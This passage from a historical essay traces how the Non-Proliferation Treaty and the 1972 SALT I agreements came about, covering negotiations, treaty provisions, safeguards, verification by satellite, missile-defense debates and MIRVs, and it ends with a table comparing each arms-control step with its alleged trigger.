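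Without the Cuban missile crisis, the hotline might have stayed in disarmament drafts for years. A partial test ban would probably have come eventually, given the fallout and the end of the big test series, but perhaps not in 1963. The crisis made leaders willing to settle for these two limited measures, which had already been designed. A complete test ban had been discussed for as long as the partial one and had much more ambitious supporters, but it still required inspectors on Soviet territory, and the crisis did not change enough minds about inspections.

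## 1958–1970: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed countries to build nuclear weapons, provided they tested them underground or not at all. A treaty against their spread came five years later. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had already raised the idea at the United Nations in the fall of 1958, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb.

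### The Irish resolutions

Disarmament talks had stalled, and Aiken wanted a smaller step that both blocs might accept. In the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll writes that Aiken feared a small state or a revolutionary group with a bomb could set off a world war. In October 1958 Aiken proposed that, during a suspension of tests, the nuclear powers would not supply nuclear weapons to other countries, and in return those countries would not make them.

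NATO governments disliked the proposal because the United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with its allies. Aiken could not win a vote on his whole draft, so he asked for a vote on a single paragraph recognizing the danger of more nuclear states. He later told the Irish parliament that the paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, and that he then withdrew the rest of the draft (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). The Soviet bloc voted in favor and Western-aligned countries abstained.

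The General Assembly adopted fuller Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960. In December 1961, with the new Kennedy administration's support, it called for a permanent treaty. The resolution passed by acclamation, which got around French objections. The Irish had worded it to avoid the question of nuclear sharing. It called on nuclear states to keep control of their weapons but did not address whether they could station them with allies.

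### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban. He replied that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Kennedy was describing what might happen if the talks failed, though people often quote the last figures as a forecast. He also had a reason to sound alarming, because he was defending negotiations that had stalled over the number of inspections.

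The secret study behind Kennedy's warning contained a lower near-term estimate. In a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who directs philanthropic funding for work on nuclear risks, cites research on what Defense Secretary McNamara told Kennedy a month before the warning. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, bringing the total to twelve. The eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow later, because he expected the cost of a weapon to fall by a factor of two to five.

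### NATO's nuclear fleet and the demand for disarmament

The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a multilateral force (MLF), a fleet of missile-armed ships that several NATO countries would crew together and control through a council. Cameron describes it as an attempt to give West Germany a role in NATO's nuclear operations while keeping an American veto over firing the missiles. Supporters hoped this would stop West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet government thought it would bring West Germany closer to having one, and would not agree to a treaty that allowed the MLF.

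West Germany was reluctant too. Konrad Adenauer, its chancellor until 1963, worried that renouncing nuclear weapons would be a first step toward neutrality imposed by the superpowers. His successors were willing to consider a treaty, but wanted assurance that their forces could still use American weapons stored in West Germany if war came.

At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1965, India, Sweden and other countries outside the alliances argued that if they agreed not to build nuclear weapons, the nuclear powers should begin to disarm. Both superpowers resisted, saying that linking disarmament to a nonproliferation treaty might prevent both. That September, the conference's eight nonaligned members settled for asking that disarmament steps accompany or follow the treaty.

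### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. US officials had already considered and rejected a preventive strike on the Chinese program, so it is doubtful that the test surprised the United States, although *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it surprised both superpowers. The greater shock was that such a poor country could build a nuclear device. Cameron quotes a CIA description of China as "near the margin of bare subsistence."

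President Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy secretary of defense Roswell Gilpatric, how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In its January 1965 report, the committee warned that India and Japan might both be close to deciding whether to build a bomb. If either went ahead, the committee said, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and it would be unrealistic to expect West Germany to hold back.

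The committee urged Johnson to seek a treaty without waiting for NATO to settle the MLF, and to press countries such as West Germany, India, Israel and Sweden hard to join. It suggested offering India protection against nuclear attack in return for a promise not to build the bomb, along with scientific projects that would bring it prestige. It also recommended a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, with cuts of perhaps 30 percent, because other countries were unlikely to go without nuclear weapons forever while the superpowers kept building more.

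It is hard to show that this advice changed policy. Johnson restricted the report to a small group of officials and never issued the order the committee had drafted to carry it out. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) includes a State Department paper from February 1966 that still assumed NATO would need some kind of shared nuclear force. The MLF was already fading by then, partly because most European governments opposed it.

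The superpowers presented separate draft treaties in 1965, but Cameron dates the decisive compromise to the second half of 1966. China had continued testing, and there was new evidence that India was moving toward a bomb. The Soviet Union accepted permanent West German membership in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discussed nuclear policy, and let the United States drop the MLF quietly. It also stopped asking for an explicit ban on existing arrangements in which allied crews trained to deliver American weapons in wartime.

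The United States and the Soviet Union had both come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat to themselves. A small country with a bomb could resist pressure from either superpower, and a regional nuclear war might draw them both in. The Gilpatric Committee had guessed that the Soviet Union was especially worried about its neighbors. Aiken had been counting on this common interest since 1958, but only China's test and the fear of an Indian one made it outweigh the dispute over NATO. The treaty was signed about three years and eight months after the Chinese test.

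### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear state.

Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear states acquire them. American officials told West Germany that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, so the United States could keep weapons there as long as it controlled them. Hood argues in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* that the text and the negotiating history leave the legality of this arrangement ambiguous. The ambiguity was deliberate, because clear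 wording either way would have lost the support of one superpower.

Article II obliges non-nuclear states not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices." The last phrase covers devices intended for mining or digging canals, because they could also destroy a city. *Report of the Representative of Mexico* (García Robles, 1968) records that Brazil and Argentina would not support the treaty while it banned peaceful explosions. In Article V, the nuclear powers offered instead to share the benefits of such explosions.

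Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also forbids any party to export nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear state for peaceful use unless safeguards apply to the material. U.S. officials had earlier been willing to drop safeguards if Moscow refused them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Draft Position Paper*, written while the MLF was still under discussion. Moscow eventually accepted safeguards on condition that they covered EURATOM, the Western European nuclear organization, which wanted to keep inspecting itself. The superpowers left the subject out of their joint draft of August 1967 and settled it the following January by letting countries negotiate safeguards agreements as a group.

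Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can help provide it to cooperate in doing so. Much of the language came from Mexico. The Mexican proposal, described in a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State, gave capable countries a "duty" to contribute. In the final treaty, this became a softer promise to cooperate.

Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date," on nuclear disarmament, and on general and complete disarmament. This wording also began with a Mexican proposal, which listed specific goals for the talks. The superpowers kept the promise to negotiate but dropped the specific goals.

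According to research Cameron cites, the treaty's main benefit for many non-nuclear states was that their neighbors would stay non-nuclear too. This suggests that the common description of the treaty, as an exchange in which most countries gave up the bomb for technology and disarmament, is too neat. Members could still trade with countries outside the treaty, and Washington was wary of cutting off important holdouts such as Brazil. On this view, Article VI, the disarmament article, mostly made an unequal arrangement easier to defend at home.

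### Signature and the holdouts

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty with 95 votes in favor. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed it on 1 July. It would take effect once those three and 40 others had ratified it. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the U.S. Senate's approval until March 1969. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, more than eleven years after Aiken's first proposal.

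India stayed out of the treaty. American diplomats reported that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi would not give up the option of a bomb "with China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines." Pakistan would not join without India, and Argentina and Chile would not join without Brazil. Even some American allies hesitated. Australia's prime minister did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for 25 years, the treaty's original term, without knowing how the region would change.

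Before anyone had signed the treaty, a State Department analyst pointed out another weakness. A country could legally build up the means to make bomb material, a stage American officials called "nuclear pregnancy," then leave the treaty and assemble a weapon. The treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, as the test ban does, and a statement of the reasons.

### Comprehensive safeguards

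The IAEA's earlier rules covered only plants and material that a government had placed under inspection. In April 1971 the agency's Board of Governors approved a model agreement for treaty members that closed this gap, at least in principle. Each member had to declare all its nuclear material in peaceful use, wherever it was, and set up a national system to account for it.

Inspectors still compared the records with a measured count of the material, but they could now do so for a whole country. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. The aim is to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb in time for other governments to react. The agency later set that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

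Governments accepted this wider coverage partly because the new agreement limited what inspectors could do inside a plant. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared for their commercial secrets, so routine inspections would take place only at agreed "strategic points." *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) argues that such compromises made the system widely acceptable but weakened it, much as the analysts of the 1940s had predicted.

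Iraq confirmed part of that prediction. It was a treaty member under comprehensive safeguards, but it worked on a bomb in secret while inspectors visited its declared sites. Other governments learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Joining is voluntary, and about 140 states had it in force by 2023. For the treaty's first 27 years, before the protocol was approved, inspections could show that declared material was in place but were poor at finding hidden programs.

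### Did the treaty slow the spread?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Four had them when Kennedy spoke, and China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since. South Africa also built six weapons but dismantled them at the end of the 1980s. The total is far below Kennedy's 15 to 25, but this comparison does not measure how much the treaty contributed, because nobody knows how many states would have acquired weapons without it.

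McNamara's list of eight is more useful. China, Israel, India and South Africa built nuclear weapons, and none of them belonged to the treaty when it did so. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, never built them, and all had joined the treaty by the end of the 1970s. This pattern is consistent with the treaty restraining its members, but also with countries joining only after deciding that they did not want the bomb.

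CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to separate these possibilities. Of 13 earlier studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for countries choosing whether to join. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify, based on its other characteristics, and compared similar countries inside and outside the treaty. The annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent outside and 1.14 percent inside. An unmeasured factor would have to be strong to reverse such a large difference, but governments hide the most important factor, which is how much they want the bomb.

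Alliances explain more than cost does about why so few countries built nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries could afford a bomb, while China, Pakistan and North Korea built theirs when they were poor. West Germany and Japan had American protection and risked losing it if they built a bomb. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, stresses how far the United States went to slow, stop and reverse nuclear programs. South Korea and Taiwan signed the treaty in 1968, then worked toward a bomb in the 1970s until American pressure made them stop. Taiwan was already a member during this work, so its promise alone had not been enough to prevent it.

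But Sweden had no formal alliance and gave up its program anyway. Cooperation between the superpowers also cannot explain why Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, or why members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely. The treaty and outside pressure also worked together. Safeguards gave governments evidence to act on, and a country that had promised not to build a bomb was easier to accuse. India's 1974 test led nuclear exporters to tighten their controls, using the treaty's export rule as a starting point.

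CSIS states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, but North Korea may be an exception. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but may have built its first weapon before it left. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly by making secret work riskier and outside pressure easier to apply. Alliances may well have mattered more for the rich countries that McNamara worried about.

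### Two classes of states

The charge that the treaty fixed an unequal order predates the treaty. Ireland's deputy prime minister, Seán MacEntee, raised it against Aiken's plan in January 1961. Italian officials later complained of "second-class status," and Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. Argentina described the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed," according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

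Defenders reply that the inequality already existed and that a world with many more nuclear powers would have been more dangerous for everyone, including countries without the bomb. This is a good argument for accepting the division in 1968 but a weaker one for keeping it indefinitely, so the dispute has centered on Article VI. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 41,000 warheads in 1972 and about 57,000 when the Cold War ended. They have since dismantled most of them, but no nuclear-weapon state recognized by the treaty has given up its arsenal. Scheinman (2021) describes a lasting split at the treaty's meetings between countries that blame the slow progress on bad faith and others that blame it on relations among the major powers.

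In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. Christopher Ford, then an American nonproliferation official, disputed this in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He pointed out that the opinion was not binding and that nobody had asked the court about Article VI. The article requires states to pursue negotiations, and its drafters had repeatedly rejected proposals for specific cuts. They also tied the elimination of nuclear weapons to a treaty on general disarmament, which non-nuclear states must also seek.

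Ford is persuasive on the wording, since the drafters knew how to write a firm obligation and did so in Articles I to III. But as he notes, the phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, which is where the superpowers did worst. They opened talks on limiting strategic arms in November 1969, a few months before the treaty took effect, so they could claim to be negotiating. The Soviet stockpile nevertheless kept growing until 1986.

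## 1964–1972: why limits on strategic arms came last

On 26 May 1972, nearly 27 years after the first nuclear test, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements to limit their own strategic arms. The United States had proposed in January 1964 that both powers freeze the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defenses, but the Soviet Union refused. Historians and former officials attribute the delay to Soviet inferiority in strategic arms, the difficulty of checking compliance, a disagreement about missile defense, and poor political relations. These explanations apply to different parts of the delay, and none explains all of it.

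### Soviet inferiority

A freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead. The table shows the number of missile launchers (the silos, pads and submarine tubes from which long-range missiles are fired).

| Year | American land-based launchers | Soviet land-based launchers | American submarine launchers | Soviet submarine launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 156 | 44 | 144 | 69 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | about 720 | 656 | 72 |
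| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,527 | 656 | 740, including those being built |

Most of the 1962 figures come from Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, which also lists 1,300 American strategic bombers and 155 Soviet ones. The Soviet submarine figures for 1962 and 1967 are from Norris and Cochran. Other counts of the early Soviet submarine force are higher because its missiles had short ranges and people disagree about which were strategic. The Soviet land-based figure for 1972 is from the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*.

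The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept building. In 1968, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 900 operational land-based launchers and expected it to pass the United States by 1970 (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate*). The Soviet government agreed to talks in June 1968, when it had almost caught up. Cameron quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow now wanted to turn its growing power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige."

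Parity best explains why no agreement came before 1968, but not why it took another four years. It also leaves out the American side. A freeze appeals most to a government whose rival is building faster, and by 1972 the United States was in that position. American officials believed that they could not compete in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972). Neither government regarded equality as a goal in itself. According to a document collection from the National Security Archive (2021), both powers rejected an inferior position and kept looking for an advantage.

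### Counting missiles from orbit

Neither side would accept a freeze that it could not check. The test-ban talks had already stalled over whether to allow inspectors into Soviet territory, and the 1964 proposal raised the same problem, because checking missiles' characteristics would probably have meant visiting the factories that made them.

Satellites offered a way around this. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first photographs from a reconnaissance satellite, part of a secret program called Corona. The satellite ejected its film in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule's parachute in midair. The Soviet Union at first denounced such flights as spying, but it had its own reconnaissance satellites by 1962 and dropped the complaint in 1963.

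Repeated satellite photographs could reveal a missile silo long before it was ready, because building one took many months and required heavy machinery, new roads and fences. By the fall of 1963, American analysts had identified 18 Soviet missile complexes with about 220 launchers in various stages of construction, of which they judged 105 to 120 to be operational, according to an estimate published by the U.S. State Department. Satellites could also photograph submarines under construction and the enormous radars that a missile defense needs.

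Officials worried about hidden missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records Secretary of State Rusk asking John McCone, the head of the CIA, whether the Soviets were using camouflage. McCone knew of no evidence that they were, though Khrushchev had boasted to him in 1959 that the Soviet Union could hide its missiles in canyons.

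The cameras also could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, how accurate it was, or where it was aimed. The CIA's count of 1,527 launchers in 1972 included 120 that might have been meant for targets in Europe. Missiles on trucks were harder to count than silos because they could move between photographs, so the United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), when the Soviet Union would not agree, the American delegation formally declared that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

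Satellites therefore made an agreement possible and largely determined what it would count. Gottemoeller notes that later treaties also concentrated on launchers and missiles because satellites can detect these but not stored warheads. But the satellites had been working for nearly twelve years when the 1972 agreements were reached, so verification explains little about why they came then.

### How a defense can lead to more missiles

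The American proposals covered defenses as well as missiles because many American strategists had concluded that defending a country could make it less safe. Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. A defense reduces that number, so the other side has a reason to build more weapons.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each and believes that 200 warheads landing on the enemy are enough to deter an attack. A surprise attack that destroyed 80 percent of the missiles would leave 200, which is just enough. Now suppose the attacker builds a defense that can stop 180 warheads. Only 20 of the 200 would get through. To get 200 through again, the other side would need 380 missiles to survive the attack, which gives it a reason to build 900 more, for a total of 1,900.

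The rival would then face 900 more missiles and might want both more interceptors and more missiles to aim at the new silos. Yet the defense would do little to protect the defender's population in an all-out war, since 820 of the 1,000 original warheads would still get through if the other side fired first. In Miller and Arbatov, Steven Miller adds that extra missiles were considerably cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so the attacker could always offset the defender's progress by buying more missiles.

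The argument assumes that each government cares mainly about its ability to retaliate. A government that wanted to limit the damage from a war, or that feared an accidental launch or a small attack by China, could reasonably want some defense anyway. In practice, uncertainty about how well the interceptors would work made matters worse, because planners on the other side tended to assume that they would work well.

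### McNamara's lunch with Kosygin

The Soviet Union was already building a missile defense around Moscow, and American generals wanted a missile defense too. On 27 January 1967 President Johnson wrote to Premier Kosygin to propose talks on limiting offensive and defensive launchers, according to a study held by the National Security Archive.

The British raised the subject when Kosygin visited London the next month. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record. Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defenses could lead the other to build more offensive weapons. But he argued that nuclear war would be impossible if every country had perfect defenses. He also objected to Defense Secretary McNamara's point that missiles cost less than defenses, asking what kind of philosophy concerned itself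 with "killing people in the cheapest possible way." He predicted that money saved on defense would go into offensive weapons.

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official digest of the meeting, records that Kosygin told Johnson on the first morning that offensive weapons, not missile defenses, were the real source of tension. At lunch that day McNamara argued for limiting offensive and defensive weapons together, and Kosygin replied that he would agree if McNamara was willing to consider both kinds. McNamara repeated that he was. Two days later Kosygin still said that the Americans wanted to limit only defenses. Johnson asked him more than once when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, and Kosygin answered that Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

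The London notes record Kosygin explaining this argument accurately, and rejecting it, four months before Glassboro. They cast doubt on Gottemoeller's account, in which the United States first put the argument to Soviet leaders at Glassboro and it baffled them. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later told Llewellyn Thompson, his American counterpart in Moscow, that McNamara had been much more convincing in private and that the large audience at Glassboro had inhibited him. According to Thompson's letter about the conversation (National Security Archive, 1967), the lunch there ended before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin also hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement raised technical objections that diplomats could not answer.

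The American government did not follow McNamara's argument consistently either. Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that by early August McNamara was drafting a speech to announce a limited missile defense against China. McNamara gave the speech in September. He explained at length why a large defense would speed up the arms race, then announced that the United States would build a small one.

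### How both governments changed their minds

By the end of 1967 some Soviet experts were moving toward the American view. At a meeting in Moscow that December, Soviet scientists proposed an agenda to their American colleagues that included keeping missile defenses "thin" (the National Security Archive has the record). When formal talks opened in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern that missile defenses were destabilizing.

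Practical experience probably mattered as much as theory. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) cites an August 1970 CIA study that found the Soviets had cut back their plans for defending Moscow. The CIA thought the Soviets had probably realized that an attacker could overwhelm the system with many warheads at once or exhaust its interceptors. The Soviet government also had reason to fear that the United States would build a better system.

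The White House was slower to accept the argument for limiting missile defenses than its public statements suggest. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that banning them was "probably not in our interest," because a ban would make Soviet retaliation more effective after an American first strike. Kissinger and Nixon wanted a missile defense called Safeguard, partly to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. In April 1970 their negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected a refusal, which would have helped it persuade Congress to pay for more Safeguard sites. The Soviet delegation showed interest immediately and confirmed its support that August.

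Congress pushed in the same direction. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over funding Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Senators objected to its cost, doubted that it would work and worried about the arms race. In June 1972, Kissinger told members of Congress that limiting defenses reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles. McNamara's argument had become official policy, but Safeguard was also easier to give up because it was expensive and had little support.

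### Vietnam, Czechoslovakia and Nixon's need for a success

Soviet leaders had treated the Vietnam War as a reason to avoid agreements since 1965, when American bombers struck North Vietnam during a visit by Kosygin. A U.S. State Department summary describes a "freeze" in relations over much of the next two years. But the two powers still signed a treaty on outer space in January 1967 and worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vietnam alone would therefore not have prevented talks on missiles if the Soviet government had wanted them badly enough.

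By the summer of 1968, the Soviet Union wanted arms talks. On 19 August, Soviet leaders invited Johnson to a summit in Leningrad in early October, and the next day Kosygin proposed opening arms talks in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August. But on the night of 20 August, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its political reforms, and Johnson postponed the announcement.

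Johnson kept trying for a summit until December, even after Nixon won the presidential election. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor as defense secretary, warned that a new team might need a year to prepare. But Nixon let the Soviet government know that he objected to a summit before his inauguration. Clifford was nearly right about the delay. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, more than 13 months after the date Kosygin had proposed.

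The lost year made it harder to limit missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The United States first flight-tested missiles with these warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion. A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to monitor, because radars can watch a missile release its warheads. Once the tests were finished, a government could put MIRVs inside missiles that looked the same from above. Talks in Geneva might not have produced a ban even if they had started promptly, because the Pentagon wanted the weapons, but by 1970 the United States was already deploying them.

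The Vietnam War had delayed the talks under Johnson, but it gave Nixon a reason to speed them up. By late 1970, Cameron writes, pressure on North Vietnam had achieved little, an opening to China had not yet come, and opposition to the war had become opposition to military spending in general. Nixon needed a success, and in May 1971 the two governments announced that they would combine a treaty on missile defense with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. This settled a long dispute in which the Soviets had wanted to limit only defenses and the Americans had insisted on limiting offensive missiles too.

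Tension with China and the cost of weapons also gave Soviet leaders reasons to limit strategic arms. Their troops had fought Chinese forces on the border in March 1969, and Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit Beijing. The planned visit may have made them keener to finish the negotiations, but it cannot explain the compromise, which was reached two months before the announcement. Kosygin had told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on construction and development, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He was probably sincere, but the Soviet Union added hundreds of missile launchers in the following years, so cost did not force it to stop early.

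### What the agreements limited

The 1972 SALT I agreements had two parts. One, the ABM Treaty, had no end date. It allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It banned nationwide defenses and those based at sea, in the air or in space. A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one in North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

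The Interim Agreement lasted five years and set unequal ceilings, which appear in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

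Either side could add submarine launchers above the starting level only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, 38 percent more. Critics such as Senator Henry Jackson thought Nixon had conceded too much. The administration could reply that the United States had many more bombers and a large lead in warheads, neither of which the agreement limited. According to NATO, the agreement also left out cruise missiles and placed almost no limits on the quality of missiles.

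The freeze was loose even on launchers. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that the ceiling on Soviet land-based launchers was 91 above the number the Soviet Union then had, which allowed it to finish silos already under construction. American officials wrote in their 1972 briefing notes that no current U.S. offensive program was affected. If the Interim Agreement constrained anyone, it was the Soviet Union, which might otherwise have kept digging silos. The ABM Treaty went further, because both countries stayed without a nationwide missile defense until the United States withdrew in 2002. Weak support in Congress and the poor performance of early systems make it hard to say how much of that was due to the treaty.

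### More warheads on the same launchers

The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so the United States could deploy far more than the 1,710 warheads it would have had with one on each launcher. Norris and Cochran record that it eventually put up to three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles. It also fitted 31 submarines, each with 16 launch tubes, to carry Poseidon missiles with up to ten warheads apiece.

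| American launchers | Number | Most warheads per missile | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Other land-based missiles | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
| Other submarine missiles | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | | 7,274 |

The number of independently aimed warheads could more than quadruple without any new launchers. The actual force was somewhat smaller because Poseidon missiles probably carried about nine warheads on average, which would make the total about 6,800.

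The Soviet Union had larger missiles and used the same loophole later. At full deployment, its new SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles filled 818 silos and could carry up to 5,840 warheads, more than twice the number on all Soviet strategic forces in 1972. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, attributes the growth in Soviet land-based warheads to MIRVs, which SALT I did not restrict and its 1979 successor, SALT II, restricted only moderately.

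American strategic warheads, including bomber weapons, rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 in January 1981, according to Pentagon figures that Norris and Cochran collected. Soviet warheads rose from 2,500 to 7,000 by the same count. Norris and Cochran consider the Pentagon's published numbers too low for both countries, but their own estimates show the same trend.

MIRVs also weakened the stability that the agreements were supposed to protect. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker must use up two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile, whereas one missile with ten warheads could destroy five. This makes striking first look more attractive and leaving missiles in their silos during a crisis look more dangerous. Thomas Schelling, who had helped develop the theory of arms control, complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers while neglecting such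 changes.

Negotiators had discussed a ban in 1970. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, but demanded on-site inspections that it could expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. Its proposal would have let it catch up and would have been almost impossible to verify. Neither side seriously tried to meet the other's concerns. Kissinger had already advised Nixon that a ban would leave too few American warheads for retaliation.

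The ABM Treaty removed most of the need to overwhelm missile defenses, which had been one of the main reasons for developing MIRVs, but the United States continued with them anyway. Cameron explains that new weapons helped win the Pentagon's support for SALT I and reassured allies who feared that the United States would no longer risk a nuclear war for them. The American lead did not last. The 1972 briefing notes had predicted that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs, and by the end of the decade critics of SALT II were warning that MIRVs on large Soviet missiles threatened American silos.

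### Limits without a crisis

The Cuban missile crisis explains the hotline, but no emergency shortly before the 1972 agreements could explain them, so they have no meaningful response lag. The Cuban crisis may even have delayed them. According to an American paper held by the National Security Archive, the Soviets had felt strategically inferior in the early 1960s, and their retreat over Cuba gave them another reason to catch up before accepting a freeze. The crisis was probably not the only reason for their buildup, since American analysts attributed part of the earlier slowdown in Soviet missile construction to technical problems that new designs were meant to solve.

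The Vietnam War, which had chilled relations in 1965, was still going on when Nixon went to Moscow. On 8 May 1972, less than three weeks before the signing, he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, which endangered Soviet ships. The Soviet leaders protested but did not cancel the summit.

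## What brought about each step

SALT I followed no crisis, so it does not fit a common account of how arms control began. In Miller and Arbatov, Steven Miller writes that the crises, near misses and other dangers of the early Cold War spurred governments to build a nuclear order. We can test that claim against the six steps in the table, which gives the time since each measure was first proposed and, where historians name a particular event as the trigger, the response lag.

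| Step | Alleged trigger | Response lag | Time since first proposal | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute, 1956 | None clear | None | Nearly 3 years | Soviet decision to join; competition to sell reactors |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Bravo test, March 1954 | 56 months | 4½ years | Each side had finished a test series; experts thought a ban could work |
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 8 months | About 5 years | It limited no weapons, and Moscow agreed to separate it from disarmament |
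| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 9 months | A little over 4 years | It left out underground tests; fallout protests; the Soviet quarrel with China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | China's first test, October 1964 | 44 months | Nearly 10 years | Washington dropped NATO's nuclear fleet; fear of an Indian bomb |
| SALT I, 1972 | None | None | A little over 8 years | Rough equality in launchers; satellites; agreement on missile defense |

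The first proposals were Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, Nehru's appeal of April 1954, the 1958 suggestions for a hotline, Aiken's 1958 draft on nonproliferation, Eisenhower's 1959 offer to ban only atmospheric tests and the American freeze proposal of 1964. Nehru's idea did come from the Bravo accident, which happened a month before his appeal. The proposals for the hotline, the partial test ban and the nonproliferation treaty were three to six years old when the events that supposedly triggered those steps occurred.

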